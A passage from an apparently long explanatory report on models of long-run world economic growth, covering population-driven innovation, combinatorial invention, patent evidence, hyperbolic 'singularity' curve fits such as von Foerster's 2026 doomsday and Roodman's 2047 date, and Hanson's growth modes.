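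Flinders Island adds very little evidence that larger populations innovate faster. Kremer gives its area as about 680 square kilometres, so at his starting density it would have had about 21 inhabitants. A group that small could easily die out through bad luck, however inventive its members were.

The comparison between Australia and Tasmania also fits the model poorly. The model predicts that their population densities would differ by only about 10% after 11,500 years. With α = 2/3, that implies Australian technology was about 3% better, which is too small a gap to explain the tools Tasmania lacked. Kremer notes that the Tasmanians once made bone tools but lost the skill. A small population may therefore lose technologies as well as invent fewer, but his main equations don't include such losses.

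The model's predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. To match the Old World, the model also needs 3.35 percentage points of annual growth per billion people, over six times what he found in the world data. He suggests the starting population may have been larger than he assumed, and that he should perhaps have treated sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. With both changes, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

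The evidence from five regions suggests that population size had some effect on technology, but five regions are far too few to estimate λ or φ, or to determine whether growth was hyperbolic.

### Paying inventors

Jones built a fuller model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). As Davidson describes it, people divide their time between producing goods, doing research and raising children. The amount of research therefore depends on how many people choose to do it, rather than on the size of the whole population. Inventors receive a share of output, and a larger share draws more people into research.

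According to Mokyr and Voth, Jones concluded from his simulation that better enforcement of intellectual property rights, which let inventors keep more of the value of their ideas, was the most important single cause of the world economy's take-off. In this account, the feedback loop between population and innovation was already operating before then.

The share of people who do research can have a large effect on the pace of innovation. If λ is 1 and that share rises from 0.1% to 1%, technology immediately improves ten times as fast. If the share stayed constant, the world would need ten times as many people to get ten times as many researchers, and a tenfold increase in population took from the year 1 until about 1900.

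Increasing the fraction of people who do research has the same effect as increasing θ and leaves b unchanged. If b is positive and population responds immediately, growth accelerates for any constant fraction above zero, and making the fraction ten times larger divides the time left until the singularity by ten. Better rewards for inventors could therefore have made the take-off happen centuries earlier, but in these equations it would eventually have happened without them.

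Jones calibrated his model, which means he chose its numbers so that its simulated history resembled the real one. The result shows that a rise in inventors' pay could have produced the take-off. It is weaker evidence that higher pay did produce it, because anything else that made research more productive at the same time, such as printing or better schools, would have had much the same effect in the model.

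### Why Britain, and why people got richer

Population size is a poor guide to which countries industrialized. Mokyr and Voth point out that France had more people than Britain, and that Britain's population had barely grown in the 50 years before 1750. China's population rose from 130 million to 420 million between 1650 and 1850 without an industrial revolution.

Kremer reasonably replies that ideas cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer because it could use other countries' inventions. On this view, the loop applies to the whole connected world, and comparing countries within it is a weak test of the loop. Broadberry (2011) notes that theorists and historians still disagree about whether to study the world or particular countries, and about how much to attribute to chance.

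China fits the loop better than it first appears to. Its population grew by nearly 0.6% a year over those two centuries, faster than the world as a whole. The loop predicts that a Malthusian economy will gain people at about the same income, not that it will industrialize.

Institutions help explain how small places could lead economically. Before Britain's rise, Europe's most successful economies tended to be city states. Mokyr and Voth suggest that dense but small populations found it easier to set up good arrangements for trade and finance. They add that the rule of law, one of the factors most reliably associated with growth, tends to be weaker in larger countries.

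Another explanation is that the source of new ideas changed. Mokyr and Voth describe an argument by the economist Justin Yifu Lin that when people improve techniques mainly by practising them, a country with more farmers and craftsmen makes more discoveries. This favoured China under the Song dynasty (960–1279), but a larger population alone stopped being an advantage once progress depended more on experiments and theory. Mokyr himself emphasizes culture, especially the growing belief among educated Europeans before the Industrial Revolution that they could use knowledge of nature to improve production. Unlike population size, this belief offers a reason why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did.

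When Kremer tested only the data up to 1960, he found signs of a break around 1800. He suggested that social or economic changes might have made each person more productive at research.

Some theories don't assume that population affects innovation. Mokyr and Voth describe a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott in which farming methods improve at a fixed rate of 3.2% per generation and factory methods at 52%. Factory methods are at first too poor for anyone to use, but they eventually overtake farming, people switch, and income starts to rise. This explains how slow improvement in unused methods could lead to a fairly sudden escape from Malthusian stagnation. But the model assumes the steady technological progress that the feedback between population and ideas is meant to explain, and because it treats the world as a single economy, it can't explain why Britain escaped first. By some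 measures, farming and industry also improved at similar rates when growth began to speed up, contrary to the model's assumption.

Galor and Weil also assume that larger populations produce more ideas, but they add education. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents when technology hardly changes, but rapid change makes that knowledge outdated. Schooling then becomes more valuable because it helps people deal with unfamiliar methods. In their model, a growing population gradually speeds up technological progress until parents find it worthwhile to educate their children. Educated children then improve technology further, which makes education even more valuable.

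Parents eventually choose to have fewer children and spend more on each, so population growth no longer cancels out the gains from technology. This explains the rise in income, which Kremer's simple model rules out by assumption. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 years for those born about a century later.

The theory is less convincing about the slow rise in income before mass schooling. In Western Europe, income per person grew by about 0.1% a year between 1500 and 1700 and 0.2% between 1700 and 1820. Galor and Weil can produce such a rise by assuming that population responds to higher income after a one-generation delay. Mokyr and Voth doubt that such a short delay could have protected the gains from extra births for hundreds of years.

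## Innovation by combining existing ideas

In the population models, innovation speeds up because there are more people to have ideas. It can also speed up because many inventions combine older ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of things to combine, so invention could accelerate even if the population never grew.

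Whether combining existing ideas leads to super-exponential growth depends mostly on how easily people can test new combinations. If people keep trying every combination, the number of inventions becomes infinite at a finite date. If testing takes time and money, growth can settle at a constant rate. Patent records show that inventors mostly combine existing technologies but have used only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

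### The Koppl–Kauffman equation

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, measure technology by M, the number of different kinds of goods. Their co-author Stuart Kauffman, a biologist, calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". In each period, people try to make new goods by modifying one good or combining several:

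M(t+1) = M(t) + p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + p₃S₃ + …

Here S₂ is the number of different pairs of existing goods, S₃ the number of triples, and so on. Each p is the chance that one such set yields a new good worth making. Larger sets are no more likely to succeed than smaller ones, and in practice Koppl and colleagues ignore sets of more than four.

Suppose there are 10 goods, which can form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 sets of four, or 375 sets in all. If one set in 5,000 yields a new good each period, and nobody modifies single goods, the first period adds 0.075 goods on average, a rate of about one new good every 13 periods.

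| Period | Number of goods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 12.1 |
| 30 | 14.3 |
| 40 | 20 |
| 45 | 33 |
| 47 | 68 |
| 48 | 236 |
| 49 | 26,000 |
| 50 | 3.8 trillion |

The first doubling takes 40 periods, and ten periods later there are trillions of goods, although the success rate never changed. Koppl and colleagues conclude that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, such as British institutions or culture. They argue that people had been tinkering the same way for at least 200,000 years, and a take-off was bound to come eventually. Rulers who seized inventions could delay the take-off by lowering the success rate, but could not prevent it.

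To compare the model with the record, Koppl and colleagues assume that

GWP = M × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where K is capital and L is population, and choose values that roughly reproduce GWP from the year 1 to 2015. This is weak evidence for the model, because they took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it. Population growth accounts for more than half of the growth in GWP since the year 1 (in logarithms), so much of the curve's shape came from the data they put in.

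The fitted number of goods, M, is also surprisingly small. If capital keeps pace with output, M has to rise only about sixfold, from 50 to about 300, to explain the rest of the growth. Kauffman and two of his co-authors have suggested elsewhere that people had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 5,000 years ago and have billions today. The fitted M therefore can't be a literal count of goods, but the equation needs a literal count to calculate the number of combinations.

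### The time to infinity

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, study a continuous version in which new goods appear one at a time, at random moments. If n goods yield r(n) new ones per period on average, the average wait for the next good is 1/r(n). The average time to infinity is the sum of all the waits:

1/r(M₀) + 1/r(M₀ + 1) + 1/r(M₀ + 2) + …,

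where M₀ is the starting number of goods. Steel and colleagues prove that this sum is finite whenever people can combine at least two goods. With pairs alone, r(n) is proportional to n(n − 1), so the waits shrink roughly like 1/n² and add up to a finite time. If people could only modify goods one by one, the waits would shrink like 1/n, and growth would be exponential.

Limiting the number of goods that people can combine therefore delays infinity but does not prevent it. The table applies the formula to the example above, with 10 goods and a success rate of one in 5,000.

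| Most goods in one combination | Average periods until infinity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 167 |
| 4 | 51 |
| no limit | 10 |

A limit on how many items can be combined makes less difference if large combinations rarely succeed. In an example by Steel and colleagues, each extra item makes a combination a hundred times less likely to succeed. With no limit, an economy that starts with 10 goods takes about 242 periods on average to reach an infinite number. With a limit of four items, their simulations from the same start took about 250 periods to reach 5,000 goods.

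The original equation proceeds in separate periods and never reaches infinity. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) point out in *The TAP equation* that each period adds a finite number of goods. If every combination succeeds, two goods become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38, but each step still takes a full period.

Cortês and colleagues also consider a world where modifying single goods is much easier than combining them. In their example, modification adds 1% to the number of goods each period, while only one combination in a million succeeds. Growth is almost perfectly exponential for about 200 periods and then explodes, with "essentially no warning". A long stretch of steady growth therefore doesn't rule out this kind of model.

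### Obsolete goods

Cars put carriage makers and harness shops out of business, so Steel and colleagues also let goods disappear at random. They prove that the number of goods then either becomes infinite or falls to zero. In ten simulations where each good had a 1% chance of disappearing in each period, the number of goods exploded in seven and fell to zero in three.

Even a loss rate that almost balances invention delays the explosion only modestly. In one of Cortês and colleagues' examples, the explosion comes after 85 periods if nothing is lost. Losses of 0.5% per period would exactly balance invention at the start, but with losses of 0.4999% the explosion still comes after 686 periods.

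The number of inventions can be kept from becoming infinite in finite time if old inventions stop being useful as ingredients for new ones. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) starts with a model in which any two inventions can combine, which gives hyperbolic growth. It then makes each invention's usefulness fade exponentially as newer ones accumulate. Eventually only a fixed number of recent inventions are worth combining, so new ones appear at a constant rate and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

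This result depends on measuring an invention's age by the number of later inventions. If usefulness faded with calendar time instead, faster invention would increase the number of recent inventions available to combine, and the number of inventions could still become infinite.

### Weitzman's limit on testing

In the Koppl–Kauffman equation, testing uses no resources and the number of people makes no difference, so a village would invent as fast as a continent. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) compares invention to crossing existing plant varieties at an agricultural research station to breed better ones. He argues that there will be more than enough potential ideas, so growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn them into usable ones.

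A simple example shows how such a limit can end acceleration. Suppose inventors combine only pairs of existing inventions, and one test in 5,000 succeeds. More inventions make the economy richer, so it can afford 100 tests per period for each invention it already has.

Ten inventions make only 45 pairs. Inventors can test them all, and the number of inventions grows by 0.09% per period. Growth speeds up until it reaches 2% per period at 201 inventions, which make 20,100 pairs, exactly as many as the economy can afford to test. With 2,000 inventions there are almost 2 million pairs, but the economy can afford only 200,000 tests, so growth is still 2%.

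From then on, the growth rate depends on the budget for tests and their success rate, and extra combinations make no difference. Growth stays exponential only if the budget grows in proportion to the number of inventions. With a fixed budget, inventors would add the same number of inventions every period, and the growth rate would fall towards zero. If the budget grew faster than the number of inventions, growth would keep accelerating until inventors could again test every pair.

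### Jones's recipes

Most combinations are useless. The economist George Akerlof reportedly compared the useless ones to chicken ice cream. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that if good combinations are rare enough, even an enormous search produces only exponential growth.

Each of N ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, so there are 2^N possible recipes, and adding one more ingredient doubles that number. Each recipe has a random productivity, and the economy uses only the best one found so far. After K recipes, the chance that the next one beats the best is about 1/K, just as the chance that today is the hottest of K days is 1/K if the weather has no trend.

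Now suppose that very good recipes are extremely rare. In Jones's simplest case, the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds z is e^(−θz), where θ is a constant. The best productivity so far, Z, is then roughly the value at which this chance equals 1/K:

e^(−θZ) = 1/K, so Z = ln K/θ.

Since K = 2^N,

Z = N ln 2/θ.

Productivity is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million, but only doubles productivity.

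Researchers have to evaluate the recipes that each new ingredient makes possible. For this Jones uses the same kind of research equation as in the population models, with diminishing returns (φ below 1). In the long run, the number of ingredients, and so productivity, grows at

λ × population growth/(1 − φ).

If λ is 1, φ is 0 and population grows by 1% a year, productivity also grows by 1% a year. If population stops growing, productivity growth fades towards zero. In this model, therefore, combining ideas doesn't sustain growth by itself, and a long acceleration would need another source, such as faster population growth.

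The result depends on how rare the best recipes are, and nobody knows the distribution for all possible ideas. A normal distribution of productivity also gives constant growth, at half the rate. But if the logarithm of productivity has a normal distribution, very good recipes are more common, and the growth rate rises exponentially. Productivity then grows double-exponentially but remains finite at every date. With a Gompertz distribution, where very good recipes are rarer than in Jones's simplest case, productivity rises by a constant amount each year and its growth rate falls towards zero.

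Jones also assumes that researchers can evaluate a huge number of recipes. Once there are 40 ingredients, adding one more creates about a trillion new recipes. He argues that people can reject bad combinations at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. This is plausible for a combination like chicken ice cream, but less so for new drugs, where a bad candidate may look as good as the rest until someone runs a trial. If each researcher could test only a fixed number of recipes a year, the number tested would grow exponentially at best. Productivity would then rise only linearly, and its growth rate would again fall towards zero.

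Jones also differs from Koppl and colleagues on whether each new invention becomes an ingredient for further combinations. In the Koppl–Kauffman equation, it does so immediately. Jones (2021), in an earlier draft of *Recipes and Economic Growth*, accepts that counting new ideas as ingredients could make the number of recipes grow much faster. He sees this as one more reason to think that evaluation is the real limit.

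### Evidence from patents

The US patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010. Of these patents, 77% combine at least two codes. The share of patents with a single code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%. Examiners have added far fewer new codes since about 1870, but about 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes throughout the period.

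Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which the share of patents with new combinations rose from 50% in the 1800s to over 75% in recent decades. The trend differs between the two studies, but combination is common in both.

Inventors are far from running out of combinations. The roughly 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs. The office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, and at that rate, with one new pair per patent, using every pair would take 33,000 years. Youn and colleagues find that the gap between possible and actual combinations has widened over time, as Weitzman's argument would suggest. The number of patents has grown roughly exponentially, whereas it should have grown at an ever-faster percentage rate if a fixed share of all combinations had succeeded.

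Inventors also don't choose combinations at random. About 40% of patents reuse an earlier combination, far more than a random search would produce. According to *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026), people start to write about two technologies in similar contexts years before a patent combines them. A model that gives every pair the same chance of success therefore describes invention poorly, though a selective search could still accelerate.

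Old technologies show little sign of dropping out of use as ingredients, unlike in the model by Solé and colleagues. Patent applications since 2000 have used 89% of all codes. But a code covers a whole category of technology, which can stay in use long after its early inventions are obsolete.

Patent counts are a poor measure of value, and Youn and colleagues make no claims about the quality of the inventions. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes an earlier study by Lee Fleming, who found that new combinations receive fewer citations from later patents on average, but that the number varies more. A growing number of combinations could therefore include many failures and a few great successes.

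Jones uses patents to test how rare the best ideas are. In Samuel Kortum's earlier model, very good ideas are common enough for each improvement to raise productivity by a sizeable percentage, so a constant flow of patents produces constant growth. US inventors did receive about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Since then the number has risen to 186,000 a year, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Economic growth did not speed up to match, so the average patent must now add less to productivity, as Jones's model predicts.

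However, changes in patent law account for some of the rise, and the number of breakthrough patents was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 before jumping. The test also can't show that combination is the cause, because patents would add less to growth if research had become harder for any other reason.

Patents are of limited help in testing whether combining ideas drove the long acceleration in world output. US records begin only in 1790, when doubling times had already been shrinking for centuries, and a patent count weights the transistor the same as a new toothbrush. The GWP curve can't test the explanation either, because models based on population produce the same shape. Steel and colleagues themselves mention another possible explanation, in which outside changes such as mass production and international travel raised the rate of invention over a century or two.

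## Curves fitted to the historical record and the dates they predict

A hyperbolic curve fitted to past population or output predicts a specific date on which that quantity becomes infinite. The best-known prediction was for Friday, 13 November 2026, but the world population on that day was a little over 8 billion.

Later fits, mostly to world output, predict a date around the middle of this century. They describe the long acceleration well, but growth since about 1980 has been slower than they predict.

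### The doomsday of 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, they reasoned, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. The curve that best fitted their data was

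N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is population, t is the date in years and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1/0.99, or 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. Each doubling takes about half of the time left.

The curve typically came within 7% of the estimates, and the margin of error on the predicted date was 5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these errors are measured from the date they had predicted themselves, so they show only that the fits were converging.

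The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests they were partly joking. The formula gives 62 trillion people for the day before doomsday, with about two square metres of land each. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

The table compares the formula with Roodman's population series, and with the report's earlier figure for 2025.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
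|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades, world population was higher than the formula predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still higher in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. By Roodman's figures, it fell below the prediction about a year earlier.

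The growth rate had dropped below the formula's much sooner, in about 1974. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula gives 1.7%. In the 1980s it was 1.7%, while the formula required about 2.4%. But population was about 12% ahead of the formula by 1974 and took almost twenty years to lose that lead, so the forecast would have looked good to anyone checking only the population total long after growth had stopped accelerating.

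Growth slowed because people had fewer children. According to Roodman, the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate by about half, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult.

Curves that level off can also fit the population record. Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, examines a model by the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in which each extra person raises the number of people the Earth can support, but by less once the population passes a certain size. Starting from the year 1, the model roughly follows the historical estimates through the rapid growth of the last two centuries, then levels off this century. Stutz adds the effect of consumption, so that a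 very large population can also reduce the number the Earth can support. Cohen published his model in the 1990s, when growth was already slowing, so he could match the slowdown more easily than he could have in 1960.

### Johansen and Sornette's oscillations

Four decades after the doomsday paper, Johansen and Sornette used United Nations population figures for the years 0 to 1998, De Long's GWP series and several stock indices. They estimated that the singularity would occur in 2052, plus or minus ten years.

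A plain hyperbolic curve fitted to Johansen and Sornette's population data gives a later date, 2078, and a B of about 0.53. They then add waves to the curve that get shorter as the singularity approaches. In their best fit, each wave lasts 37% as long as the one before. They had found similar patterns in materials about to break and in stock markets before crashes.

The waves are only 5–10% of the main trend, but including them cuts the typical error by about three-quarters and moves the predicted date from 2078 to 2056. A second solution with waves fits less well and gives 2079.

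The better fit is weak evidence that the waves are real, because the waves add three adjustable numbers to a curve that already had four, and there are few data points. In the best fit, a wave that starts in the year 0 ends around 1300. The population series has only three estimates for that period, for the years 0, 1000 and 1250. The two solutions are also 23 years apart, so a margin of ten years looks too narrow.

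Johansen and Sornette stress that population and GWP point to the same date, but they did not estimate a date for GWP. They tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn and judged that the curves fitted quite well. They also fitted the curve to the logarithm of GWP, so the fit depends on whether GWP is in dollars or billions of dollars.

They predict a date of 2053 from the Dow Jones index, which the Foundation for the Study of Cycles had extended back to 1790. They obtained the date with a more elaborate wave formula, after discarding most of the solutions because some of the parameters looked implausible. Rising inflation may account for some of the acceleration in the index, since taking logarithms does not remove inflation.

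The same formula predicted that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. It ended 2025 at about 48,000.

### Doubling time against the size of the economy

One can also test for hyperbolic growth without choosing a date. If the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size raised to the power B, a plot of doubling time against size on logarithmic axes is a straight line with a slope of −B.

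AI Impacts plotted De Long's GWP figures in this way, without his adjustment for new goods. Each time the economy doubled, its absolute growth, in dollars a year, rose by a factor of between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, or about 2.8 to 3.4. Under exponential growth, the factor would be 2.

In hyperbolic growth, dC/dt is proportional to C^(1+B). The same holds for gross world product (GWP), so each doubling multiplies its absolute growth by 2^(1+B). B is between 0.5 and 0.75, so the growth rate rises by 41% to 68% each time the economy doubles. The time left until the singularity is 1/(Bg), where g is the current growth rate. At growth of 1% a year, that is between 133 and 200 years. AI Impacts gives about 200 years.

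The predicted date of the singularity depends heavily on the period used to estimate the growth rate. Growth between the years 0 and 500 implies a date between 1700 and 2000, and growth between 500 and 1000 implies one around 2100. Growth between 1300 and 1950 implies a singularity in the late twentieth century, which didn't happen. AI Impacts finds that growth fell well behind the trend during that century and is unsure how much weight the trend deserves.

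### Roodman's random shocks

A plague that kills a third of the population leaves fewer people to have ideas, so it can delay growth for centuries. An early invention can likewise bring growth forward. Von Foerster and colleagues, like Johansen and Sornette, fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error, so in their models a plague lowers population for a while without changing the curve's later path.

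Kremer's regression partly solves this problem by starting each period from the population people had actually reached. But it adds a single random error to each period's growth rate, whether the period lasts ten years or five thousand. It also leaves out how a shock early in a period affects growth later in it. If his equation is right for five-year periods, applying it to two in a row does not give the equation he uses for ten-year periods.

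Roodman therefore puts a random shock into every instant of growth:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

Y is GWP, s measures how much growth comes from reinvesting output, and δ is a constant rate of decay or growth from other causes. The last term contains the random shocks, dW, whose size depends on σ. Without that term and δ, this is the ordinary equation for hyperbolic growth.

The equation gives a probability for every possible GWP at any later date, given GWP at one date. Roodman can therefore find the parameters that make the actual record most probable, and check whether the observations are consistent with the probabilities the fitted equation gives. He tried the method on simulated histories in which he knew the true B. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for a method like Kremer's.

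Roodman chose the form of the equation's random term so that he could solve it exactly, and he warns that this choice may misrepresent how random history has been.

### An infinite economy in 2047

Roodman prefers data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. Annual figures include short-term booms and slumps that tend to reverse, which could make the estimate of B too low. His estimate of B from these 35 observations is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises its growth rate by about 47%.

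A statistical test firmly rejects constant exponential growth. This does not show that growth was hyperbolic, because Roodman did not compare his equation with double-exponential growth or with growth that levels off.

Starting from gross world product in 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. The 95% margin of 16 years reflects uncertainty about the median. Random shocks also spread individual paths around that date. With Roodman's best parameter estimates, output becomes infinite between 2039 and 2059 in about nine in ten paths.

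Under the fitted equation, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This figure assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the real chance of an economic explosion.

The results are very different if the data begin a million years ago. When that series uses annual figures after 1950, the fitted equation gives early humans a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories takes off. Perhaps our ancestors were lucky, but Roodman also suggests that one set of parameters may not suit the periods before and after the development of language.

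### How unusual recent growth is

To test whether the Industrial Revolution broke with earlier growth, Roodman fitted the equation only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and GWP was again above the 90th percentile. The four values since 1990 were at low percentiles.

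The preferred fit fails a test of whether high and low results come in random order, as they should if the equation is right (p = 0.007). The results cluster instead. The fit passes a test of whether the results are spread evenly between high and low, but Roodman cautions that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a problem.

The next table shows why the results cluster. It compares actual growth in each period with the rate that Roodman's fitted equation, without the shocks, gives for the start of that period.

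| Period | Equation (% a year) | Actual GWP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

Growth was far above the equation's rate from the late nineteenth century to the 1970s and has been below it since. The equation smooths over both the industrial take-off and the later slowdown.

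No single recent decade's growth is very improbable under the fitted equation, which gives roughly a one in four chance of growth as slow as in 2010–2019, or slower. The stronger evidence against the equation is Roodman's finding that GWP has landed lower and lower in the predicted range since 1960.

The gap also affects the predicted date. For GWP at its 2019 level, the equation gives growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual 3.5%. The median date of 2047 therefore requires growth to speed up almost at once. If growth starts from the actual rate instead, with the same B and no shocks, the hyperbolic formula gives a date of about 2071.

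### When growth uses up resources

Roodman's simulation of resource depletion, in which output takes off and then collapses, uses a separate model with five inputs: technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources. He chose its parameters for illustration and did not fit it to the GWP record, so the simulation gives no date or probability for a collapse.

With a fixed stock of natural resources, output in this model can still become infinite, because the other inputs keep growing. In the version that collapses, the stock renews itself by 0.1% a year, and each unit of output uses up 0.01 units of it. The stock therefore shrinks once annual output exceeds a tenth of its size.

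The shortage has little effect at first. Output depends on resources raised to the power 0.1, so losing half of them lowers output by only 7%, and losing nine tenths lowers it by 21%. Growth in technology and capital can easily offset these losses, so the economy keeps growing and depletes its resources ever faster, until they run out and output falls to zero.

### What a fitted date is worth

Roodman also fitted the equation to other data, which gives a better idea of the uncertainty than the margin on any single date.

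| Data | B | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, by decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, but annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE to 2019, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, but annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.56 | 2175 |

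The earliest data have little effect on the predicted date, so errors in them are not the main reason to doubt it. Leaving out everything before 10,000 BCE moves the date from 2041 to 2047, or from 2060 to 2073 with annual data. When Roodman reduced the ancient GWP figures by up to 63%, with smaller changes to later and more reliable ones, the date was 2050. Multiplying the ancient figures by up to 2.7 instead gave 2043.

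Recent data affect the predicted date more. If the series stops in 2000, the median predicted date for the singularity is 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of data moves it to 2047. Using annual figures after 1950, instead of one per decade, makes the predicted date 26 years later. The date predicted from De Long's series has already passed.

Von Foerster and colleagues' fit to population data predicted 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years. Roodman's population fit, which includes the decades of falling birth rates, gives 2175. The two fits also use different data and methods, but no margin calculated in 1960 could have allowed for the fall in birth rates that followed.

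Johansen and Sornette ran a similar check on their population fit. Removing up to three of the earliest estimates, or up to two of the latest, made little difference. Removing the latest three, which left the data ending in 1970, changed the result markedly.

The formula for the time left, 1/(Bg), explains why the predicted dates keep getting later. With B at 0.55 and growth steady at 3% a year, the singularity is always about 60 years away. A forecaster who repeated the calculation every ten years would get a date ten years later each time.

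## One continuous acceleration or a few separate jumps

Roodman's fitted curve underestimates growth from the late nineteenth century to the 1970s and overestimates it after that. This pattern would also appear if growth had jumped to a new rate and then stayed near it. On that view, history consists of a few long eras with fairly steady growth rates, and a hyperbola only smooths over the jumps between them.

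World growth clearly sped up for several centuries after 1500. For the 6,500 years before that, the standard population figures show no overall acceleration, but they are too unreliable to rule one out. Newer archaeological evidence shows many regional surges and declines, which fit neither a smooth curve nor a few steady eras very well.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised 2000), describes world output as a series of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time.

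Hanson used De Long's GWP series, including the extra factor of four for new goods. For the time before 10,000 BCE, he substituted newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million people about 750,000 years ago. The second figure is probably a mistake. Roodman points out that the area and population density in the original source multiply to 9.65 million people.

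The table gives Hanson's preferred fit. Its first row, the growth of the largest animal brains, is there for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 250 times |
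| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 9.2 by 2000 | 140 times |

For farming and industry, the doublings measure how much each mode added to what earlier modes alone would have produced. Farming multiplied output by about 200 and industry by about 600. De Long's factor of four accounts for two of industry's nine doublings.

Hanson's curve has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. However, his curve has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so we should expect his to fit better even if growth accelerated continuously.

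### How one mode gives way to the next

Hanson joins the modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If x is the old mode's term and y the new one's, total output is

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, Y is the sum of the two terms, as it would be for two economies that don't interact. When a is very large, Y is close to the larger term, so the switch between modes is sudden. When a is between 0 and 1, the modes complement each other and the switch is gradual.

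Differentiating the logarithm of Y shows why. The growth rate of output is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). The ratio of the new weight to the old one grows at a times the difference between the growth rates. For the new mode's weight to rise from 10% to 90%, this ratio must rise 81-fold, which takes

ln 81 / [a × (new growth rate − old growth rate)].

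Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. With these values, the formula gives about 2,400 years for the switch to farming, which is less than three farming doubling times. It gives about 430 years for the switch to industry, or nearly 70 industrial doubling times. If the terms had been added together, the switch to industry would have taken only 40 years.

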